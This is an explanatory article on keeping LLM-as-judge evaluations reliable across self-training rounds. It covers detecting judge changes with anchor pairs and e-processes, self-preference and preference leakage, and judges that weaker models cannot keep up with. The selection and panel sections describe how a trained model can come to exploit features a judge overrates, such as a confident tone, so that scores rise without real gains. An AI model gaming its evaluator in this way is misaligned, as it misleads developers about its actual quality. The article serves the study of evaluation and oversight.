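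With pass/fail grades, the responses on which the judges disagree are more informative than the totals. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, the old judge passed 405 of the round 2 responses and the new judge passed 425. The new judge might have passed 20 responses that the old one failed and agreed on the rest, which would fit a more lenient pass mark. Or it might have passed 60 that the old judge failed and failed 40 that the old judge passed. The judges would then disagree about 100 responses, and changing the pass mark could not make them agree. The standard error of the 4-point shift is about 0.9 points in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

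A small comparison in *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, fits the lenient pattern. GPT-4o rated 12.1% of 190 responses as fully compliant with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 rated only 4.7% that way. GPT-4o was the more lenient judge in all 14 disagreements.

Grading the earlier rounds with the new judge matters because the version shift may differ between rounds. Suppose the old judge passes 82% of the stored round 1 responses and 81% of the round 2 responses, while the new judge passes 83% and 85%. The version shift is then 1 point in round 1 and 4 points in round 2, and scores fall between rounds under the old judge but rise under the new one. Subtracting 4 points from every new score would make the two series match at round 2, but it would give 79% for round 1 instead of the old judge's 82%.

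Double scoring reveals this disagreement but cannot show which judge, if either, is right, because it compares the judges only with each other. In the example, neither judge's scores showed a drop close to the true 6 points.

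## How can a change in the judge be told from a change in the model?

Double scoring measures the effect of a replacement that the developer knows about. But a provider can point a model name to a different model, or a colleague can edit a prompt, without telling the developer. Re-scoring the anchor pairs can detect such changes, because only a change in the judge can systematically shift the scores of stored responses. It does not show whether the change was in the weights, the prompt, the parser or the provider's software.

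### A method for continuous monitoring

Li designed an anchor check for products in constant use, such as chatbots. A cheap judge scores every response, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the strong judge has become stricter. To tell which, Li has the strong judge re-score a randomly chosen anchor pair after every few responses.

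Each re-scoring gives a gap, the judge's score minus the human grade, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge gives 0.8 and people gave 0.6, the gap is +0.2. Li compares the gap with a baseline, the average gap across all the anchors when monitoring began. Only a departure from the baseline counts as a change, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people. If it has always scored 0.1 too high, its baseline is +0.1.

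Single gaps vary a lot, so the method needs a measure of evidence that builds up over many re-scorings. Li uses an e-process, which works like a gambler's running total. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each re-scoring that the gap will be above the baseline:

new total = old total × (1 + λ × (gap − baseline) / 2)

Here λ is the size of the stake, which may depend only on earlier gaps. With λ = 1, a gap 0.2 above the baseline raises the total by 10%, and a gap 0.2 below lowers it by 10%. Li caps the stake so the total can't become negative.

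If the judge hasn't changed, these bets are fair and the gambler gains nothing on average. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, someone who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting money. Reaching that amount is therefore strong evidence that the judge has changed. On data with five grading criteria, Li runs ten e-processes, one for a more lenient judge and one for a stricter judge on each criterion. An alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

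A separate set of e-processes tests whether the product's own scores have fallen. The two alarms together lead to one of three verdicts:

- None: neither alarm sounds.
- Judge: the anchor alarm sounds, and if the product alarm sounded first, it did so no more than a set number of items earlier.
- System (the product): the product alarm sounds, and the anchor alarm does not sound before it or within that number of items after it.

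The set number of items is the guard window. It is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may go off before there is enough evidence from the anchors. A longer window allows more of that evidence to accumulate but delays the verdict. If the judge and the product both change, the intended verdict is "judge", because a changed judge's scores no longer reliably show what happened to the product.

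### What the simulations found

Li tested the method on two human-rated datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains assistant responses rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. Li ran 60 simulations per condition.

To test a real version change, Li replaced the original strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave higher average scores on eight of the nine criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07. These shifts were small compared with the differences on single items. The two judges gave the same score to only 63% to 84% of the items, depending on the criterion. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge re-scored them.

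| Anchor pairs | Re-scoring rate | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 items | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | 1 per 8 items | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| 200 | 1 per 5 items | 60 of 60 (100%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

At the highest rate, the median delay before the alarm was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or 100 to 111 re-scorings. The lowest rate allowed only 45 re-scorings between the change and the end of the stream, which probably explains most of the misses.

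In the runs where the only change was a new judge, the method never blamed the product, partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge mostly gave higher ones. Li's other real change was a harder test, in which the judge remained Gemini 3.1 Pro but a new prompt told it to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. With 200 anchors and a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly blamed the product in 29 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 of 120 on TL;DR. Widening the window to 300 items reduced these errors to 10 and 0.

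Using too few anchors can be worse than using none if the developer trusts the method's diagnosis. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors re-scored once per 20 items, the method raised an alarm but wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. In those runs, the developer would have looked for a fault in the product, when the judge had changed.

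These results come from a single-author preprint, and the 60 runs are not fully independent. Li had each judge score each item once, then drew different random streams from the saved scores. The 60 detections out of 60 therefore all concern the same change of judge, from a Pro model to a smaller Flash model, which is not a typical update. A separate comparison in the preprint gives a 97% detection rate for the same condition, possibly because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change.

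### False alarms from repeated testing

A z-test is a simpler way to monitor the anchors. It compares the average of the most recent gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if an unchanged judge would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time. Li describes repeating this test after every new observation as standard industry practice. On streams where nothing changed, the repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with 3% on both for the e-process.

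The 5% limit applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. Each further test is another chance for an unlucky run of gaps to cause a false alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives this as the reason ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when people keep checking the data. If 12 monthly checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over a year would be 46%.

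Older methods can control false alarms too, but they may miss small changes. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the baseline over time, and set its alarm level using 60 separate streams with no change. On HelpSteer2, the test raised false alarms in 8% of runs and detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8%. On TL;DR, it raised false alarms in 3% of runs and detected the change in only 40%.

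### Checking the judge between rounds

Self-training proceeds in separate rounds, which makes the check simpler. Before grading a round's responses, the developer can have the judge re-score every anchor pair. The result is ready before the model's new scores exist, so no guard window is needed. A set of 200 anchors would provide, all at once, about twice as many re-scorings as Li's method typically needed to detect the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash. At the price used earlier for 500 gradings, re-scoring the set would cost about $0.60 per round.

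The developer should compare the scores item by item, subtracting the judge's original score for each anchor from its new one. The human grade cancels out:

(new score − human grade) − (old score − human grade) = new score − old score

The developer can therefore detect a change in the judge without human grades, but needs them to find out whether the judge agrees with human graders more or less than before.

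*LLM Judges as Raters* tested this kind of check with a paired t-test on the differences between essays' old and new scores. When the judge had not changed, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Monitoring the judge's agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the large shift between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 only 77% of the time, and it did not show the shift's direction or size.

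For pass/fail grades, the developer can count how many anchors switched in each direction. Suppose people passed 160 of 200 anchor pairs, and the judge originally passed 164. The developer plans 12 checks and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across them, so the limit for each check is 5% / 12, or about 0.4%. The table compares each of the first three checks with the judge's original grades.

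| Check | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Judge now passes | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 165 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 171 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 178 | 0.1% |

A judge that samples its output will switch some grades by chance. If the judge hasn't changed, a switch is equally likely to go in either direction, and the probabilities in the last column are based on that assumption. The second check would have raised an alarm at the usual 5% limit but does not at 0.4%, while the third raises one even at 0.4%.

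By the third check, the judge's bias on the anchors has grown from +2 to +9 percentage points. If the model's score on the frozen set also rises by 7 points in that round, the change in the judge could account for the whole rise. The developer should hold back the scores and look for a change in the model name, prompt, settings or parser. A developer who can't restore the old judge has to treat the changed judge as a new one and have it grade the stored responses.

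Comparing the number of switches in each direction detects only a net shift. If 20 anchors switched from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, the counts would match, but the judge might now rank responses differently, which is one of the three failures that Zhang and Yang describe. To catch this, the developer can compare the total number of switches with the number between two runs of the original judge on the same anchors. Much of the random switching between runs can come from the temperature setting. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated runs, depending on the judge.

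Dividing the 5% among 12 checks requires the developer to fix the number of checks in advance, and each check ignores the evidence from earlier ones. An e-process avoids both problems. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that evidence of this kind from different times can be multiplied and remain valid, so the running product can carry over from round to round.

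But an e-process needs an accurate baseline. Li's baseline was exact because the saved scores never varied. A live judge that samples its output gives a slightly different average on each run. If the baseline happened to be a little low, the judge would seem to have become slightly and permanently more lenient, and over enough rounds the e-process would raise a false alarm. Averaging several runs of the original judge reduces this error.

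A hosted judge can also change between the anchor check and the end of grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* checked for this with 12 fixed essays that every judge was meant to score at the start, middle and end of data collection. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, could not score any of the 12 on a later run because the provider had restricted access to it. Re-scoring the anchors before and after grading would serve the same purpose in a round of self-training, though the second run counts as another test.

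### What old responses cannot reveal

Steady anchor scores are evidence of a steady judge only for the kinds of response the anchors cover. Li pools the anchors from all topics, so a change in how the judge grades only code questions, for example, would be harder to detect. The method also assumes that the human grades remain valid. If people's standards have changed since they graded the anchors, a judge updated to match the new standards would appear to be getting worse.

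A more serious limitation is that a pinned judge can pass the check and still misgrade the new responses, as in the example with 500 prompts. Li's simulations do not test for this, because they treat any fall in the unchanged judge's scores as a real fall in quality. That assumption is in doubt in self-training. If the anchor scores are steady and the model's score falls, the responses have changed, but perhaps in style rather than quality.

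The resulting error can reverse a comparison between models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found. Fiedler had Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B answer multiple-choice biology questions, removed the final answers from their responses, and asked an unchanged judge, Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Of the responses with correct final answers, the judge accepted 97.5% of Qwen's but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's scores put it 11.5 points behind.

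Suppose Qwen 2.5 had been the round 1 model and Gemma 3 the round 2 model. The anchors would have been Qwen's responses, and re-scoring them would have shown no problem, because the judge was the same throughout. The developer also could not have used those anchors to correct the new scores. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on Qwen's responses, the estimate became worse and put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points.

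Successive versions of one model will usually resemble each other more than these two models do, so the error between adjacent rounds may be smaller. Biology was also the worst of the four subjects Fiedler tested. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the same judge put Gemma 3 behind by 3.8 points. Some of the judge's apparent errors may also be reasonable judgments, since it assessed the reasoning while the answer key recorded only the final choice. If the judge rejected a correct answer because the reasoning was weak, that would count as an error.

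## Can a fixed judge favour the model it grades?

A pinned judge can favour the model it grades. If the favouritism grows from round to round, it looks like progress.

A fixed judge can come to favour the model it grades in three ways. The judge may prefer text that resembles its own, and training may make the model's text more like it. The judge or a related model may have written some of the training data. Or a related judge may have selected the training data, so that each round keeps whatever that judge overrates. Most of the evidence comes from single comparisons, not from successive rounds of training.

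### Preference for familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own responses above equally good responses from other models. It is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own responses the highest scores may have written the best ones.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two explanations. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each answer, and the same nine models then acted as judges. The analysis fits this equation, leaving out a constant for each grading criterion:

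judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias

The self-bias term applies only when a judge grades its own answer, and the family term only when it grades another model from its own family, such as one GPT model grading another. Suppose the leniency is 0, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's answer and an answer from a model outside its family, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's 0.4.

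The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a difference of that size can change which model ranks higher.

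Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges favour responses from their own model family. Four judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, chose between responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and none graded its own text. The Qwen judge seemed to favour Qwen by 16 percentage points over the other families, but about half of that gap came from the quality of Qwen's responses. To remove the effect of quality, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' choices on the same responses. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge, 7.6 points more than their average of 54.4% under the other three.

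All four model families scored higher with their own judge than with the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and 6.7 on average. Accounting for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons did not reduce the effect. Because this measure compares the judges with each other, it would miss any preference that all four share.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that more capable models often favoured their own answers as much as weaker ones did, or more. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality, meaning that the two answers' scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. To remove each judge's general preferences in style, they took the baseline from pairs that did not include its own answers. The method's weak point is that two other models decided which answers were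 equal. When people sorted 1,000 responses, chosen because their scores were close, their groupings matched the automatic decision for 79.8% of pairs.

Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability to words in a relative's response as to words in other models' responses. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

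If familiarity does matter, self-training could change a judge's bias in either direction. Training that moves the model's style towards the judge's would raise the model's scores, and training that moves it away could hide a real improvement. A developer with an open-weight judge can record the average probability that the judge assigns to each round's responses. If that probability rises steadily, the developer has a reason to distrust a rise in scores.

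A judge may also favour models outside its own family. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them. Two models from different companies could therefore be similar enough for one to overrate the other.

### A study that found no self-preference

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. People had fixed the list's wording, so the judges could not recognise a writing style. Each model made 30 selections of 20 items, and the same models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them.

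Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.18 points after controlling for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. Two judges put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Without them, the effect fell to 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero. A different analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

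This result suggests that high self-scores may not reflect bias, but it doesn't contradict the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. Their judges graded related models' output rather than their own, and they read ordinary prose. If judges favour familiar wording, they should show little preference on a task with no original wording. A model in self-training writes its own prose, so the studies of prose are more relevant to it.

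Chae and colleagues also found that the average score was about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described a selection as the judge's own than when it described the same kind of selection as another model's. This happened whether or not the label was true, so developers can easily avoid the bias by not telling the judge who wrote a response.

### Training data written by the judge or a relative

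A model can learn a judge's style from its training data even if the two belong to different families. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the resulting bias preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained three copies of Mistral 7B (the students), one on each set of answers. The three source models then judged the students against each other on two public benchmarks.

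Every judge graded the same students, so differences in student quality cannot explain the judges' disagreements. The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own source model exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If each student had a win rate of 60% under its own source model and 40% under the other judge, its average would be 50% and the score would be 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

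For GPT-4o and Gemini the score was 23.6%, equivalent to a split of about 62% to 38% if the two judges were equally biased. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The size of the problem therefore depends on the models. The score also does not measure which judge was closer to human opinion.

Li and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini students to test weaker links between the judge and the data.

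| How the judge relates to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote it | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote it | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote it | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote it | 2.8% |

The second row is the closest to self-training. A Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote new answers, and a fresh Mistral model was trained on those. The judge favoured the second model nearly as much as the first, although none of the second model's training data came directly from the judge. A developer who starts self-training with data from the judge should therefore not expect the bias to disappear after one round.

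When Li and colleagues mixed the judge's answers with human-written data, the bias rose with the judge's share, and they found no safe threshold. The bias was greater for smaller student models and for subjective questions, and lowest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

When asked whether they recognised a student's work, the judges did about as well as guessing, while a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses to neutralise their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias comes from style. This experiment used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

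### Selection by a related judge

In many self-training methods, the model writes the training data and a judge decides which responses to keep. If the evaluation judge makes the same errors as the selecting judge, selection can gradually train the model to make more of the mistakes that both judges miss.

The figures below are invented and use the round 1 pass rates from the earlier example. Some bad responses have a feature that the judge overrates, such as a confident tone.

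| Responses | Written | Judge passes | Kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 95% | 760 |
| Bad, without the feature | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Bad, with the feature | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The judge passes 60 of the 200 bad responses, or 30%. The feature appears in a quarter of the model's bad responses, but in half of those the judge passed. If half of the next version's bad responses had the feature, the same judge would pass 40% of them. After another round of selection, it would pass 50%. If a fifth of all responses were bad in every round, the judge's bias would grow from +2 to +4 and then to +6 percentage points.

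Selection normally improves the data too. Only 60 of the 820 responses kept for training, about 7%, are bad. A model that reproduced this set exactly would be much better than before, and the judge would slightly underrate it. The bias grows only if the model learns the overrated feature more readily than it learns to give good answers.

Li and colleagues tested a similar setup for one round. They trained a Mistral model on human-written data, then sampled two responses from it for each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better response, and the model learned from these choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for data that the judge had written. A judge can therefore pass on some of its preferences through selection alone, but the effect was small, and we can't infer from one round what would happen over ten.

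Zhang and Yang looked for a cumulative effect over six rounds of text revision, without training a model. A model from a neutral family revised 40 research proposals using a judge's feedback. It also revised 20 of them without that feedback. A judge from another family then graded the results.

The proposals improved by 0.30 SD on a fresh scoring by the first judge. The other judge scored proposals revised with feedback 0.06 SD higher than those revised without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and Yang conclude that any gain specific to one judge was smaller than 0.26 SD, but that gains of 0.10 to 0.25 SD remain possible and might accumulate over more rounds.

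The comparison is less direct than it seems, because an improvement that only the first judge could detect would not appear in the other judge's scores. Zhang and Yang also checked whether gains disappeared under the other judge mainly for proposals that two versions of a judge had scored differently. They found no clear link, but with 40 proposals they could have detected only a fairly strong one.

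The judge also had no memory of earlier rounds, and the revising model's weights never changed. In self-training, a preference that the model learns in one round carries over to every prompt in the next. The result is evidence against rapid exploitation of a judge under mild conditions, but it provides little evidence on whether exploitation builds up slowly during training.

### Choosing an unrelated judge

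A judge from another family avoids the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it can still favour a model it has taught, as GPT-4o did among the Mistral students. A developer should list every model that wrote, filtered or ranked the training data, along with the model that training started from, and choose a judge unrelated to any of them. The list may have gaps because most companies do not disclose their training data.

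Changing the judge's instructions is a weaker remedy. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 human-labelled comparisons that included answers from models trained on its output. GPT-4 wrongly chose these answers more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points. With a prompt designed to reduce the bias, the difference was 18.3 points. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges compare answers on one criterion at a time, which cut self-preference by an average of 31.5%. A pinned judge needs these measures from the first round.

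Using separate judges for selection and evaluation addresses the third problem, as long as their errors differ. In the example above, an evaluation judge that passed 30% of bad responses with or without the feature would still pass 30% as the mix changed, so it would not reward the model for adopting the feature. If both judges overrated a confident tone, separating them would not correct that error.

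Developers also have to keep the evaluation judge out of every decision about training. A developer who uses its scores to choose a checkpoint or tune the selection prompt is using it as a selecting judge. Scoring each round with both judges is an easy check. If the selecting judge's scores rise and the evaluation judge's do not, the model may have learned the selecting judge's preferences. If both rise, the model may have improved, or both judges may be making the same error.

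### Panels of judges

A panel averages the scores of several judges, which dilutes a bias that only one of them has. Suppose that over several rounds every judge's bias grows by 4 percentage points because they all overrate long answers, and that the bias of one judge, which is related to the model, grows by a further 8 because of that relation. That judge alone would overstate the model's progress by 12 points. A panel of four that included it would overstate progress by 6 points, and a panel of three unrelated judges by 4. Adding more judges with the same bias toward long answers would not bring the error below 4 points.

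The choice of judges on a panel affects its verdicts. In tests by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge related to one of the two competing models reached a different verdict from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one model family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of verdicts. A panel is therefore harder to keep fixed than a single judge, because losing any member changes the measurement.

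Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, argue that a panel's variety matters more than its size, and that adding judges who agree poorly with the others can make it less reliable. They also propose weighting each judge by how well it agrees with the rest. This removes judges that answer at random, but if three judges share a blind spot and a fourth does not, the method would reduce the weight of the judge that was right.

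Judges can agree because they all recognise quality or because they all make the same mistakes, and agreement alone doesn't show which. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges from different developers with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

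| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level that people reached among themselves. A developer who saw only the judges' scores could not have detected this difference. On task quality, which depended on requirements that a grader could verify, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the human level.

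Averaging more judges did not close the gap, because it moved the scores toward what the judges had in common rather than toward what people thought. Responses about values have few requirements that a grader can verify, so a panel's agreement on these responses is weak evidence that people would agree with the panel.

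## What happens when the trained model outgrows the judge?

A pinned judge stays as capable as it was in round 1, while self-training is meant to improve the model. Once the model outperforms the judge on the questions in the frozen set, the judge may mark correct answers wrong because they are unfamiliar, and miss subtle faults. In the worst case, the judge gives lower scores as the model improves.

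### Questions the judge cannot answer

Judges grade much less reliably when they don't know the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how to account for a lease, and 40 more came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then acted as judges and had to pick the correct response from a pair.

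Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it got wrong. Phi 4, a smaller model, scored 0.67 and −0.08, so its agreement on questions it got wrong was no better than chance.

Judges miss some faults even when they have the relevant text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites recent findings that judges can overlook edits that should change their verdict, and that judges checking citations accept claims the cited passage does not support. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

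### How scores can fall as the model improves

Dorner and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Their judge answers each question itself and marks a response correct if it matches that answer. The proof assumes that every question has two possible answers and that every model under evaluation is right wherever the judge is right.

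Suppose there are ten yes/no questions. The judge can reliably answer six of them, the round 1 model seven and the round 2 model nine.

| Questions | Judge's own answer | Round 1 model | Round 2 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 8–9 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Correct answers** | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| **Responses the judge passes** | | 9 | 7 |

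The judge marks only one of the round 1 model's answers wrong, its correct answer to question 7. On questions 8 to 10 the model and the judge are both wrong, and their answers match because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The round 2 model answers two of those three questions correctly and loses two points because its answers no longer match the judge's.

If the judge answers a share a of the questions correctly and the model a share b, then

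judge's score = a + (1 − b)

The first term is the share of questions that both get right, and the second is the share that both get wrong. A model that gives the same answers as the judge scores 100%, and a perfect model scores only a.

The assumption that a better model is right wherever the judge is right is fairly realistic. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that a more accurate classifier is usually right on nearly all the items that a less accurate one gets right. A self-training model may also improve on questions that the judge can answer, and those gains raise its score. The score might therefore climb while the model catches up with the judge, then level off or fall.

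An exact reversal is possible only when the questions have two options. With more options, the models and the judge can give different wrong answers to the same question. If none of the models' wrong answers matched the judge's, both models in the example would score 6, and the judge's scores would show no progress.

Real judges also read the response, and a good explanation can change their verdict. In tests by Krumdick and colleagues, most judges did somewhat better than chance on questions they could not answer. A judge that always sided with its own wrong answers would have done worse. For written responses, a judge is more likely to barely detect an improvement than to score it as a decline.

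Dorner and colleagues illustrated the problem with models from 2023 and 2024, all since superseded. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, GPT-4 was 84% accurate. They used its answers to grade Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical versions improved by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. They also had Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard. Both judges got the rankings badly wrong, though Llama's ranking did not completely reverse the correct order.

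### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

A developer can't rule this out by checking that the judge usually agrees with people. As described earlier, if the agreement rate is r, the bias can still be as large as 1 − r, by Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 2. It reaches this limit when all the judge's mistakes go in the same direction.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, compared its judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the raters accepted 72.0% and the judge only 62.1%. That bias of −9.9 percentage points is close to −11.7, the largest possible at that level of agreement. Some of the answers the judge rejected were correct but less specific than the official answer. This was a routine check, not a test of a weak judge, but a model that outgrows its judge could produce the same pattern if its correct answers differ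 from those the judge tends to accept.

The judge's bias can go in opposite directions for two models, so its ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), where r is the judge's agreement rate. At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. To guarantee the correct ranking of two rounds that differ by 2 points, the judge would need more than 99% agreement in each round.

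In the earlier example of 500 prompts, the judge passed 95% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. Suppose the share of good responses now rises from 80% to 90%.

| | Round 1 | Later round, same error rates | Later round, unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would pass | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Good responses the judge passes | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Bad responses the judge passes | 30% | 30% | 30% |
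| Judge's pass rate | 82% | 88.5% | 82% |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 92.5% | 86% |

Even if the judge's error rates stay the same, it measures only 6.5 points of a 10-point gain. If it also rejects more good responses because they are unfamiliar, the measured gain disappears. In that case, the share of good responses it rejects rises from 5% to 12%, but its agreement with human graders drops by only 4 points, which few developers would find alarming. Developers should therefore track how often the judge rejects good responses separately from how often it accepts bad ones. They should use human grades from the current round, because an agreement rate from round 1 is not enough to justify using the judge in round 10.

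### The shelf life of a judge

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges evaluate responses from newer models in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges from three open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three training methods. The main test used older and newer models' responses to difficult mathematics problems. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

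Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model and had to pick the correct one. Singh and colleagues counted a verdict as right only if the judge picked the correct solution in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for problems the judges had not seen in training.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
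| Judge trained on weak models' responses, moving from weak to strong responses | −0.9 to −6.2 |
| Judge with no special training, moving from weak to strong responses | −2.7 to −4.7 |
| Training on strong instead of weak responses, tested on strong responses | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Training on strong instead of weak responses, tested on weak responses | −3.3 to +2.1 |

Every judge did worse on the stronger models' responses, even though the problems were the same. Outdated training data cannot fully explain the drop, because untrained judges lost about as much on average (3.5 points) as trained ones (3.6 points). The stronger models' mistakes were probably harder to find. Training on newer responses still helped in every case, so outdated training data also mattered.

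On MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test, the trained judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points, so how quickly a judge becomes outdated depends on the subject. The gap between the study's weak and strong models is larger than most single rounds of self-training would produce, and both tests use only questions with definite answers.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to continue training the old judge on newer responses. Singh and colleagues recommend this as a compromise, but on unseen mathematics problems it raised accuracy on strong responses by at most 4.5 points, and one of the three judges did not improve. Training a new judge by the same method raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.0 points. Both approaches produce a different judge, whose scores need the same checks as any other replacement's.

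Judges were usually more accurate on problems they had seen in training, even when the solutions were new. This could help when the evaluation uses a frozen set of prompts. A developer could train a judge on human-graded responses to those prompts before round 1 and then keep it fixed, though later changes in the responses could still make it less accurate.

### Reference answers and rubrics

Giving a judge model the right answer can make up for many of the gaps in its knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges no reference answer, the judge's own answer, or an expert's answer. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, on questions that each judge had answered wrongly.

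| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

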